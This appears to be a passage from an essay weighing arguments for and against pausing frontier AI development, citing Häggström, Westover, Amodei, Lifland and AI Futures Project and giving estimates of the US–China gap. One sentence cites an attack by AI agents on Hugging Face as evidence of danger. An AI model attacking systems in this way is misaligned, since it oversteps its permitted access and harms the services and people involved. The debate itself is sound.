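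Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not make the drive safe, so the driver has to stop. He later decided that Amodei's offer amounted to slowing to 85. Westover argues that even a driver who knows exactly where the cliff edge is shouldn't wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He adds that stopping today proves a company is serious, whereas rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. That objection applies to every pause trigger, however accurately it is measured.

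If the available tests are worthless, the decision to pause rests on what people already believe and how they weigh the two mistakes. With the earlier nine-to-one weighting, someone who puts the chance of being past the threshold at 20% should stop, and someone who puts it at 5% should continue. So besides poor measurement, Lifland and Häggström need the claim that the danger is already likely enough or close enough to justify stopping. Westover offers some evidence for that claim, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and embarrassing security failures at AI companies.

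The opposing argument is that an early pause comes when extra time is least useful. Amodei says that proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Leicht adds that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle during an international agreement could enable a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed.

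The first part of this argument has weakened with time. If current models are so informative, researchers could study them during a pause that began today, and the 2023 objection no longer applies. The remaining claim is that the next models will be even more useful, which must be weighed against the chance that one of them is dangerous. Even AI Futures Project was divided in the summer. Some members thought aggressive pacing was clearly worthwhile right away, while others thought its effect would be neutral or slightly good.

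Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. On the first point, AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it learns so much from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar figures, a lag of six or seven months that would be 13 or 14 if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow closely behind. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates suggest that a pause of some months is feasible, but that the many years Lifland wants would need China's agreement.

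Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This pause trigger has no stated condition, and thezvi doubts Amodei would recognise the moment and then stop. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.
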